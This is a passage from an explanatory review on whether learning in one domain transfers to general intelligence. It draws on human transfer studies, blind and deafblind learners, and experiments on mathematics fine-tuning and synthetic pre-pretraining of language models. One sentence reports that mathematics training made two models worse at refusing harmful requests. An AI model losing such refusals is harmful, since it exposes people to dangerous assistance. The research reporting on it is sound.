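To test this, Huh and colleagues took about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the captions to language models and the pictures to vision models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The alignment score was the average share of neighbours that a language model and a vision model had in common. Better language models generally scored higher, but the best score was only about 0.16, so most neighbours differed. That is still far above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, since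 ten neighbours are 1% of a thousand items. Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it, because larger networks score higher on several measures even when their representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, the convergence in overall arrangement mostly disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Text and images therefore seem to share local structure, such as that dogs resemble wolves, but perhaps not the same overall arrangement. Agreement is also easier in a small collection. Among a thousand varied pictures, a beagle's nearest neighbours may be any other dogs, whereas among millions they would have to be other beagles in similar poses. This shared local structure may be enough to match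 "dog" with pictures of dogs, but counting the dogs that are jumping is harder.

### What a recipe leaves out

Writers state many facts about the physical world directly, such as the temperature at which water boils. A model can learn these facts with little understanding of physics. The main limitation of learning this way is that writers leave out what everyone knows. Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs as an example of how word use can differ from the world. People seldom write that a dog has four legs, but they do mention when a dog has three, so a model that only counted phrases might overestimate how many dogs have three legs.

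Text only implies other facts. Few people have written that a grand piano will not fit in a microwave oven, but the sizes of both are easy to find, and a system that has learned them can work out that the piano won't fit. The maps of cities and dates suggest that language models learn many facts of this kind. The orbit experiment is a reason for caution, because the transformer could have worked out distances and directions from its data but relied on shortcuts that were good enough for its training task. More text does not necessarily solve that problem, but a greater variety of tasks might, because a shortcut that works for one task often fails at the next.

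Skills are different because ordinary text leaves out the numbers they require. Suppose a robot sweeping a floor has 20 motors in its arm and hand, and each needs 50 commands a second at 10 bits per command, for a total of 10,000 bits a second. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits a second, so dictating ten seconds of sweeping would take around 43 minutes. Smooth movements compress well, which would make the dictation much shorter, but the recording would still suit only one broom on one floor. Ma and Narayanan are right that digital signals can capture continuous movement as precisely as anyone needs, but people hardly ever write those signals down, and usually couldn't if they tried.

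Even so, text can greatly reduce how much experience a skill requires. Physics textbooks give the friction on a sliding broom as roughly μ × N, where N is how hard the broom presses on the floor and μ depends on the two surfaces. No book gives μ for a particular broom and kitchen floor, but a robot that knows the formula can estimate μ from one push, whereas a robot without it may need hundreds. This works only where someone has found a formula simple enough to write down, and nobody has yet published one for folding a fitted sheet, for example.

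## What do human minds show about learning in one domain and succeeding in another?

Humans can fold sheets and prove theorems, so both sides of the dispute cite human minds as evidence. Evolution shaped the brain for survival long before anyone did mathematics, which seems to favour starting in the natural world. Psychologists have also found that practice at one task seldom helps with a very different one. But people who are blind from birth, or who can barely move, still develop general intelligence.

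### Mathematics with a brain shaped by survival

Homo sapiens has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and writing for about 5,000, so natural selection has had little time to adapt the brain to written symbols. Our distant ancestors needed to find food, make tools, avoid predators and get along with each other to survive; they didn't need to prove theorems. Brains that did these things well could also, much later, learn algebra. Competence can therefore carry over from the natural world to a symbolic domain, at least in humans.

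For mathematics, evolution mostly gave humans an ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing algebra, and a mathematician spends some twenty years on lessons and exercises, most of them in symbols. This resembles DeepMind's move from Go to chess, which kept the learning method but started the training again. The resemblance is imperfect because a newborn's brain already has some built-in structure. Many animals can judge which of two groups is larger, and children can combine small sets of objects before they start school. School arithmetic may build on this sense of quantity.

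There is some experimental evidence that practice with intuitive number can improve formal mathematics. In *Effects of Non-Symbolic Approximate Number Practice on Symbolic Numerical Abilities*, children in Pakistan practised adding quantities approximately, without numerals. They then did exact sums faster than children who had practised adding line lengths or comparing brightness, and were just as accurate. But the benefit may not last. In *Effects of a 3-factor field intervention on numerical and geometric knowledge*, a very large study in India, games based on intuitive number and space improved preschool children's mathematics, but the researchers found no reliable effect a year later.

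None of this shows that a mind couldn't learn from symbols first and then succeed in the natural world. Evolution had to start in the natural world, just as it could only produce minds with bodies.

A better argument for a one-way route is that the natural world includes symbolic activities, but not the reverse. People cut tallies into bones and play chess with wooden pieces, so they get some practice with counting and rules, whereas a chess program gets no practice with liquids. This is a good reason to expect little transfer from chess to cooking, but a weaker reason to expect little from text or mathematics, which describe many other things. Greek geometers studied ellipses some 1,800 years before Kepler used them to describe planetary orbits, though he still needed observations of Mars to find out that ellipses were the right curves.

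### Marking words and guessing areas

Nineteenth-century teachers often justified Latin as general exercise for the mind. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this kind of claim by training people in one narrow skill and measuring whether their other skills improved. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s, and were tested on similar tasks before and after. In another, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They became much better at judging rectangles but improved less on other shapes.

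The two psychologists concluded that practice at one task improves performance on another only where the two share identical elements. These elements could be ideas as well as habits. For example, someone who has learned what 49 square centimetres looks like as a rectangle can compare a triangle with it. One participant noticed that they tended to guess too low and could correct for this on any shape.

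They also pointed out that their experiments measured how well people did a second task, not how quickly they could learn it. Practice on one task might leave someone no better at a new one at first but help them improve faster. This matters because general intelligence includes the ability to learn. Most later studies of transfer have the same limitation.

### Chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises

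Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. This may be because chess makes people more intelligent or because more intelligent people take up chess. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined experiments in which children took chess lessons, took music lessons or did exercises in working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. Far transfer here means improvement in something only loosely related to the training, such as mathematics or general reasoning.

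The studies measure effects in standard deviations. Suppose trained children improve by 6 points on a test, untrained children improve by 4.5 points, and the standard deviation is 15. The effect is (6 − 4.5) / 15 = 0.1 standard deviations. The result depends heavily on what the untrained children do. Children in a passive control group carry on as usual, while those in an active control group do some other new activity, so they share the trained children's excitement and expectation of doing better.

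| Training | Outcome | Effect with passive controls | Effect with active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Cognitive and school tests | 0.34 (all studies, nearly all passive) | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | Cognitive and school tests | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | Cognitive and school tests | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory | Other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

When trainees are compared with active control groups, the benefits of music and working-memory training for distant tasks almost disappear, but memory exercises still improve performance on other memory tasks. The figure for chess comes from a single study, so it is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

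*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) extended the analysis to adults, video games and exercise games, with almost 22,000 participants. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12, and 0.04 with active controls. An effect of 0.04 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

They then corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Small studies are imprecise, so they reach statistical significance only when the measured effect happens to be large. One correction fits the line

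effect = a + b × standard error

to all the studies and takes a, the predicted effect in a perfectly precise study, as the true one. With this and similar corrections, the average fell to 0.00. The exact zero is a little less impressive than it looks, because where the evidence for an effect was weak, Sala and colleagues generally chose whichever estimate was closest to zero. But the uncorrected 0.04 was already very small. They call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition".

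That is too strong, because they tested a limited set of programmes, mostly lasting weeks or months. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, list other meta-analyses that found far transfer, including from computer programming. Still, the human evidence does not support the idea that learning chess would make a machine generally intelligent.

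The evidence gives equally little support for expecting wide transfer between tasks in the natural world, such as from laundry to driving. However, the participants already had years of experience in the world before their few weeks of training. Nobody has grown up learning only chess, so the studies cannot show what learning from a single domain would produce.

### A year of school

School lasts much longer than any of these programmes and covers far more. But more intelligent pupils tend to stay in education longer, so researchers must separate the effect of schooling from the reasons people get more of it. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people that used three methods to do this. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so we can compare the results with those for chess and music.

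| How the studies isolated the effect | Gain per extra year | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Compared adults who had similar scores before their education diverged | 1.2 IQ points | 0.08 |
| Used laws that made pupils stay at school longer | 2.1 IQ points | 0.14 |
| Compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points | 0.35 |

The lowest figure may still be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that errors in the first test can create an apparent benefit from higher education. Suppose two students both score 110, but one was having a bad day and would usually score 115. That student is more likely to go to university and to do well on the next test, even if university has no effect on intelligence. The highest figure has a different problem, because its studies included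 many tests of material that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the rest.

The studies of school-leaving laws avoid most of this, and similar studies have reached similar conclusions. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* used changes in the minimum leaving age to conclude that schooling makes people better at finding their way, as measured by a video game. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, found that schooling improved working memory, reasoning and knowledge in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11.

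It is unclear whether school improves one general ability or many separate skills, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell from their data. If it improves separate skills, pupils gain breadth by studying many subjects, with little transfer between them. That would still fit the idea that an AI system could become general by training on a mixture of subjects. Much of what pupils do at school is reading, writing and sums, although they also spend the day among objects and other people.

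Some transfer between subjects does occur. Gilbert and Kim analysed a trial that randomly assigned 30 American schools to a reading programme or to ordinary teaching. Pupils in the programme read about science and social studies over three years. Fourteen months after it ended, they also had higher mathematics scores than the other pupils. Better reading accounted for about half of the gain. The mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems, so language was an element of both subjects. Language is also an element of many other tasks, which may be why learning to read is so much more widely useful than learning chess.

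### Potatoes, onions and long division

If learning in the natural world gave people general skills, children who calculate at work should find school arithmetic easy. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with children who sell goods at markets in India (*Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, 2025). Researchers posed as customers and bought unusual amounts. For example, 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo and 1.4 kilos of onions at 15 rupees a kilo cost 16 + 21 = 37 rupees, which leaves 163 rupees in change from a 200-rupee note.

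In Kolkata, at least 95% of the children worked out the right amount by their second try, most of them in their heads. But only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a written school test, and only 3% could solve a similar problem read aloud. Most had stayed at school long enough to have covered division. They did better on imaginary sales of unfamiliar goods and got about half right, so they had not simply memorised prices.

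In Delhi, Banerjee and colleagues compared working children with schoolchildren of the same age with little or no selling experience. In written division, 56% of the schoolchildren succeeded, compared with 15% of the working children. In a pretend market, only about 60% of the schoolchildren found the right total, even with pen, paper and no time limit. More than a third of the working children solved one harder market problem, but only 1% of the schoolchildren did.

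Nobody assigned the children to work or school at random, so the two groups differed in more than their experience of markets. Even so, the results are some evidence against the idea that knowledge gained in the natural world is automatically more general. A child can handle real money well and be unable to use the same arithmetic on paper. The reverse also happens, so a model's exam results may not reflect its practical ability.

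### What people blind from birth know about colour

Colour is the closest thing to a fair test of what people can learn from words alone. Nobody can hear, touch or smell it, so people who have never seen must learn about it almost entirely from what others say. The philosopher John Locke thought they could learn that marigolds are yellow but would never really understand what that meant.

Blind people understand a good deal about colour and sight. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know red is closer to orange than to green. In a Johns Hopkins University study described by the National Eye Institute (2021), people born blind understood, as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and why. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults also make almost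 identical judgements of similarity in meaning among visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". Blind children use "look" and "see" appropriately.

There are also gaps in what blind people know and how they use it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people both knew that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. This is a little like the model that could predict orbits but did not use distance to work out forces, although people who cannot see colour have good reason not to sort by it.

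These findings support the view that language can convey the structure of a domain to someone who has no direct access to it, but they do not show that language could do this for every domain at once. A blind child handles bananas, knows that they grow and ripen, and talks about them with people in the same room. When someone explains that ripe bananas are yellow, the child already knows what the other words refer to. Harnad's argument about dictionaries is consistent with this, because it requires only some words to have a direct connection to the world.

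The brain also adapts to a missing sense. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that in people born blind, the brain region that normally handles vision responds to language and may help with complicated sentences. The missing sense may therefore leave extra capacity for the others, so a blind person's brain differs from a sighted person's in more than its lack of visual input.

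### Learning words through the hands

Laura Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, lost her sight, her hearing and most of her sense of smell and taste to scarlet fever at age two. When she was seven, Samuel Gridley Howe began teaching her at a school for the blind in Boston. He stuck labels with raised letters on objects such as spoons and keys. She learned to match each label to its object by touch, then to put the word together from separate letters. At first, Howe thought she was only imitating him. After some weeks, she seemed to realise that she could use the letters to tell someone else what she was thinking. She later learned to converse by spelling words into people's hands, and to read and write.

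Turing cited Helen Keller as evidence that a machine might not need eyes or legs. An illness took her sight and hearing at 19 months. In 1887 her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of Keller's hands under a water pump and spelled "water" into the other. Keller later took a degree and wrote several books. She could already communicate to some extent when Sullivan arrived, because she had begun to speak before her illness and used dozens of gestures with her family.

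A later case shows the need to check what a pupil could still perceive. In the 1970s, four students from a Soviet school for deafblind children in Zagorsk graduated from Moscow State University. Soviet accounts described them as deafblind from birth and took their success as proof that education alone can form a mind. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev (2023), in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, write that all four had learned to speak before losing their sight and hearing. Two still had some hearing, and the other two could see well enough to travel around the city alone. Dubrovsky was a leading critic of the Soviet account at the time, so he is not a neutral source.

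Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, has argued from cases like Keller's that language can make up for missing senses. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that these cases show the opposite, and Efimov and colleagues agree with Mitchell, because the teaching relied on touch and usually began with gestures. Both sides have a point, since most of what Keller knew about history and distant places came to her in words, but she learned her first words with the help of touch, as water ran over her hand.

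### Growing up with little movement

The psychologist Jean Piaget believed that infants learn about objects by acting on them. On a strict reading, a child who cannot pick anything up should have trouble learning what objects are. In 1973, Claire Kopp and Josephine Shaperman described a child born without arms or legs whose mental development was broadly normal. Such a child can still roll over, turn towards a sound and explore things with the mouth, so the case is stronger evidence that children can learn about objects without hands than that they can do so without acting.

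Larger studies have looked at spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Many children with it never walk, and those with the most severe form never sit up unaided. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues gave 96 children and adolescents with the disease a test of reasoning with patterns. They averaged about 110, compared with 107 for their healthy siblings and 104 for other healthy children. However, some of them could walk, and the group as a whole could move far more than a child with the most severe form.

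Children with that form may do less well. In 2017, Graziela Polido and colleagues tested some of them using eye tracking and found that they had more trouble matching pairs of items than healthy children did. It is hard to know why, because the disease may affect the brain directly, but children who depend on ventilators also often miss school and have fewer chances to play. Cerebral palsy is even harder to interpret, because the brain injury that limits movement can also limit thinking.

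Children who cannot move much can still make things happen. They can look at a toy until someone brings it closer, or ask for it once they can talk. The passive kitten in Held and Hein's carousel had no such influence over what it saw, which may be one reason it fared worse than these children do.

### Nobody has learned from text alone

| Who | What they lacked | What they still had |
|---|---|---|
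| People blind from birth | Sight | Hearing, touch, movement, conversation |
| Laura Bridgman | Sight and hearing from age two, most smell and taste | Touch, movement, a teacher |
| Helen Keller | Sight and hearing from 19 months | Touch, smell, taste, movement, a teacher |
| The Zagorsk students | Most sight and hearing, after learning to speak | Touch, movement, some sight or hearing, teachers |
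| Children with spinal muscular atrophy | Much of their strength and movement | All the senses, conversation, some movement |

No single sense, then, appears to be necessary for general intelligence in humans, and a child can develop it with very little movement. Bridgman and Keller developed it without sight or hearing, though each had both for more than a year before losing them. But the deafblind pupils could explore with their hands, and the children who could hardly move could see and hear. No case shows that a person could develop general intelligence with none of these abilities, and no case could, because a teacher would have no way to reach a child who could not see, hear or feel anything.

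No human has ever learned from text alone, as some language models have. These models also learn differently from people, so it is hard to predict from human cases how much their lack of contact with the world matters. They read far more text than people do, which might make up for having no hands, as conversation makes up for much of what blind people cannot see. Or they might need more contact with the world than Keller did, because they begin without anything evolution gave her.

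## Does training on symbolic tasks improve ability in other domains?

Researchers can give an existing language model extended training on mathematics alone and then test it on programming, planning and conversation. If learning never transfers outside the domain where it happened, as the inference from narrow success assumes, the other scores should not improve. Some teams have also trained new models on meaningless patterns before training them on any text. Both kinds of experiment have produced gains outside the training domain, but also losses, and researchers still disagree about how much of the gain remains in a fair comparison.

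### A course in nothing but mathematics

By mid-2025 many developers had released language models with extra training in mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 of them and found that most had become better at mathematics without becoming better in other domains. To compare the models, the team calculated the relative gain on each test, so that a rise from 20 to 30 counted as 50%. They averaged these gains within each group of tests and defined a transferability index:

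index = 100 × average relative gain on the other tests / average relative gain in mathematics

An index of 100 would mean that the other scores rose by the same proportion as the mathematics scores. A negative index means that the other scores fell.

Models trained with reinforcement learning had a higher index than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked solutions, while reinforcement learning has it generate its own and makes the successful ones more likely. But the models also differed in size, design and data, so Huan and colleagues trained one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, both ways on the same set of problems. The worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning came from a larger Qwen model.

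Both versions improved greatly at mathematics, from an average of 27.7% to 49.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning. They differed on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation. The average on these tests fell from 45.7% to 21.1% with supervised fine-tuning (an index of −41) but rose to 53.2% with reinforcement learning (an index of +29).

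The +29 is less impressive than it looks, because relative gains are largest where a model starts lowest. On the conversation test, reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. The gains on the group's other three tests were 9%, 1% and 14%. The average across all four is 52%, about 29% of the 176% gain in mathematics, which gives the index of 29. Without the conversation test, the index would be about 5. A model fresh from pretraining also tends to produce rambling text instead of answering, so its low starting score may partly reflect the form of its responses.

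### The same problems, opposite results

A later experiment used mathematics problems from the same collection, 48,000 of them, on two different models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-14B-Base and to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. In each of 200 steps, the model attempted 512 problems 16 times each, about 1.6 million attempts in all. These are some of the scores before and after, in per cent:

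| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
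| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Mathematics scores rose on every test except one, where Gemma fell from 14.0% to 13.8%. Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of 14 tests and Gemma on four, and on eight tests one model's score rose while the other's fell. Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, whereas this version of Qwen had no such training, so the models differed in more than their original data. Still, training on the same problems made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma.

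The two studies also report different results for Qwen. Huan and colleagues found it very slightly better at following instructions after reinforcement learning on mathematics, while Cheng and colleagues found it almost seven points worse. Both teams measured a planning score of about 66% after training, but the starting score was 10.7% in the earlier study and 54.3% in the later one. Both teams started with the same model, so most of the gain in the earlier study probably came from how the team prompted it or marked its answers. The later study's gain of about 12 points is still substantial, given that the reinforcement learning used only mathematics.

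Some losses look more like changes of habit than lost knowledge. When prompted for five facts about axolotls, a kind of salamander, the original Qwen wrote one correct call to a software tool. After the mathematics training, it wrote the same call but failed because it went on to request the tool's output, make up more of the exchange and repeat the call. Training a model to keep working on a problem may make it less likely to stop when it should. Both models also became worse at refusing harmful requests, although nothing in the mathematics problems encouraged this.

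Supervised fine-tuning again harmed performance in other domains more than reinforcement learning did. Gemma's scores fell on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen's fell on ten, although Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME rose further than with reinforcement learning, to 63.0%. Both models fell to 0% on a science test where they had scored 42% and 37%. They more likely stopped answering in a form the test accepts than forgot all their science.

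Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen on a mixture of the same mathematics problems and 5,000 programming problems. It scored higher in both programming and mathematics than it did with mathematics training alone, including 46.2% instead of 33.1% on the 2024 AIME. The mathematics improvement seems to be transfer between two symbolic domains, although the team trained only one model on each mixture and cannot rule out luck.

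### What the model tries first

To explain the mixed results, Cheng and colleagues divide solving a problem into choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In their theory, reinforcement learning affects other domains mainly through the choice. Strategies that succeed on the training problems become more likely, and the change spreads to new problems that the model represents in a similar way. If training continues to its limit, only the strategies with the most support from the training problems survive, and they keep their original proportions:

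probability afterwards = probability before / total probability before of all surviving strategies

In this invented example, a model facing a new problem would try strategy A, B or C with the probabilities below, and the training problems reward A and B equally but never C. The last column shows what the theory predicts for supervised fine-tuning if the worked solutions always use A.

| Strategy | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitating solutions that use A |
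|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

If the new problem needs A, and the model carries it out without mistakes, reinforcement learning raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.625. If the problem needs C, the rate falls from 0.2 to 0. The model has learned no new strategy. It may still be able to carry out C, but it never uses it. A problem that needs B becomes easier after reinforcement learning and impossible after imitation, which would explain why supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting.

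The theory can also explain why identical training can have opposite results. On a problem that can be solved with either A or C, training lowers this model's success rate from 0.7 to 0.625. A second model starts with probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.1 for C, and spends the other half of its attempts on a useless strategy D. The same training eliminates both C and D, so the second model's success rate on that problem rises from 0.4 to 0.75.

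There is some direct evidence that training narrows the range of strategies a model uses. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after the mathematics training, and used another language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used one of them, binary search, in all 16 answers.

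However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new. If the original model had used one 5% of the time, it would still have been absent from all 16 answers 44% of the time. To help distinguish new abilities from rare ones, the team also let the models try some problems 1,024 times. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the original Qwen solved 27 at least once and the trained one solved 25, although the trained one was twice as likely to succeed on a single attempt. On a puzzle called BoxNet, training raised the share of problems solved at least once from 34% to 51%.

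Even the BoxNet result does not prove that the model learned something new. If a model finds a successful strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of finding it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the strategy ten times as common, that chance rises to 64%. The problem would go from almost always unsolved to usually solved. For practical purposes that may be as good as a new ability, but the model could already find the strategy occasionally before training.

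The theory simplifies a great deal. It assumes a fixed list of strategies and a fixed way of representing problems, and in real training C would become rarer without disappearing. It also explains results better than it predicts them, because almost any pattern of gains and losses would fit some choice of probabilities, and nobody can yet measure in advance which strategies a model will associate with a new task.

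### Method and topic

If strategies are what carries over, practice should help most with problems that need the same method, even when the topic is different. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,000 problems in probability and combinatorics, half of which called for an invariant and half for double counting.

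An invariant is a quantity that stays the same throughout a process. If each move in a game replaces two numbers on a board with their sum, the total never changes, so the last number left must equal the original total. Double counting means counting the same things in two ways. If everyone at a party counts the hands they shook, the counts add up to twice the number of handshakes, so an odd number of people cannot each have shaken exactly three hands.

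The team trained models on one combination of topic and method and tested them on another. For instance, before testing on probability problems with invariants, they trained one copy of a model on combinatorics problems with invariants and another on probability problems with double counting. They did this for all four combinations, so each set of problems served once as the match in method and once as the match in topic. Any advantage from one set having better training material would therefore cancel out in the average.

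Matching the method beat matching the topic by an average of 10.8 percentage points across five models. In a second experiment, with 800 problems in number theory and geometry, the average advantage was 14.3 points. Matching the method did better in all 40 pairings of a model with a test set, even though the problems with the same topic were more similar in wording. Before training, a small Qwen model solved 28.8% of the combinatorics problems that use invariants. Training on invariants in probability raised this to 50.8%, while training on double counting in combinatorics lowered it to 22.9%.

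In the second experiment, the advantage was about 25 points on problems that used the pigeonhole principle, but less than 4 points on problems that required counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them from the total. The pigeonhole principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. Many pigeonhole problems have an answer such as "one more than the number of holes", so the models may have learned a formula for the answer as well as a way of reasoning. The pigeonhole problems may also have been better teaching material, which would affect these separate figures but not the average across both methods.

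Goudarzi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their results do not directly test the theory about reinforcement learning, but they are consistent with its emphasis on strategies. They also fit Thorndike and Woodworth's 1901 conclusion that practice carries over between tasks that share elements, including ideas. What counts as the same domain therefore depends on what a system has to do. Probability and combinatorics often use the same methods despite their different subject matter, while two problems from one textbook chapter may share little besides vocabulary.

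### Brackets and grids before words

A model trained on mathematics has usually been trained on an enormous amount of text already. Researchers can remove that advantage by first training a new network on patterns that a simple program generates. They call this stage pre-pretraining because ordinary pretraining on text comes next. The patterns have no meaning, so any benefit must come from their structure.

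Nested brackets are the simplest example. Every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type, and pairs may not cross, so ([]) is allowed but ([)] is not. Many experiments use a looser version in which pairs of different types may cross. In both versions, a model has to keep track of which brackets are still open, and some may be hundreds of symbols back. This is a little like reading a sentence whose subject and verb are far apart.

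Cellular automata produce more varied patterns. An automaton starts with a row or grid of cells and repeatedly updates every cell according to the values around it. Suppose a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. If everything beyond the edges counts as 0, the row 00100 becomes 01010 and then 10001. Someone shown only these three rows could try to infer the rule and predict the fourth.

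Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used 12 × 12 grids whose cells had ten possible values. For each training sequence, a different small neural network with random weights supplied the rule for updating the grid. A model could not memorise all the rules, so it had to infer each one from earlier grids in the sequence. To avoid grids that quickly froze, the team kept only sequences that a file-compression program could not shrink to less than half their size.

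Models with up to 3 billion parameters were trained on 164 million tokens of these grids, then on text, mathematics or code. Their final perplexity was roughly 4% to 6% lower than that of models not trained on the grids, and they learned up to 1.6 times as fast. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Gains on problem-solving tests varied, and the best-of-32 score on school mathematics questions rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

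*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of patterns, including brackets, sorting and removing duplicates. The researchers first gave tiny transformers a memory task, in which the model sees 30 labelled items and has to give the one with a certain label. Practising on nested brackets beforehand raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols in the practice sequences that had worked best, so it had come from the order of the symbols and not from which symbols appeared.

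Larger models trained on a few million tokens of such patterns needed less text to reach the same accuracy in predicting it. One model needed only 55% as much web text, and others needed 67% as much code and 86% as much mathematics. Different patterns helped with different skills. Training on a simple cellular automaton improved addition when the digits came in reverse order, but didn't improve performance on the memory task.

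Only some of what the models learned from the patterns was useful afterwards. Transformers have attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a sequence, and other layers that process each position separately. After training to remove duplicates, a tiny model scored 18.9% on the memory task. When Jiang and colleagues kept only its attention layers and reset the rest, it scored 88.9%. Lee and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came from the attention layers, and that keeping some of the other layers made the model worse at learning web text. For ordinary language, however, Jiang and colleagues found that the other layers helped more than attention, and nobody has explained the difference.

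### Are the patterns worth the computing?

The benefit of training on patterns has to be compared with what the same computing could achieve if used differently. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) gave every model a fixed computing budget and used up to 10% of it for patterns and the rest for text. Models trained partly on patterns never predicted text better than models that used the whole budget for text. This held even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, so the text-only models had to reread the same text repeatedly. It also held for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens.

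Stern and colleagues then examined the starting weights, the random numbers that fill a network before training. The typical size of these numbers affects how well the network learns. When the team repeated one of the experiments by Lee and colleagues with the original settings, training on the grids lowered perplexity by 5.4%. The team then made the starting numbers that represent each token 50 times smaller. This change alone lowered perplexity by 9.0% for the model that had never seen the grids, and training on the grids no longer made a noticeable difference.

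Earlier teams had considered whether their gains came from better starting weights. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which kept their sizes but destroyed their arrangement, and the benefit mostly disappeared. Lee and colleagues found that training on the grids worked better than using starting weights meant to resemble those of a trained model. These checks are good evidence that the models learned real structure from the grids. But that learning gives no lasting advantage if a model with good starting weights soon learns the same structure from text.

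A further experiment supports this interpretation. Stern and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed and added training on the patterns, which required extra computing. With the best starting weights for each method, the patterns helped when the model was trained on 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, roughly as much language as a child hears. The advantage was gone by 1 billion tokens. The models also began to forget the patterns as soon as training on text started. Mixing the patterns into the whole of training prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve text prediction.

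*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, from a month earlier, reached a more favourable conclusion about larger models. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. Models trained on brackets first usually averaged about one point higher on ten tests of reading, science and common sense. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while a model that skipped the brackets scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket training used about 1% as much computing as the full run on text.

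| Study | Largest model | What the patterns competed with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | Nothing, or an extra stage of text | Roughly 4% to 6% lower perplexity |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Nothing, or a larger amount of text | Same prediction accuracy with 55% to 86% of the data |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 7 billion | Nothing, or an extra stage of text | About one point higher on ten tests |
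| Stern and colleagues | 0.9 billion | Nothing, or an equal amount of computing on text | A gain only with little text, and none at equal computing |

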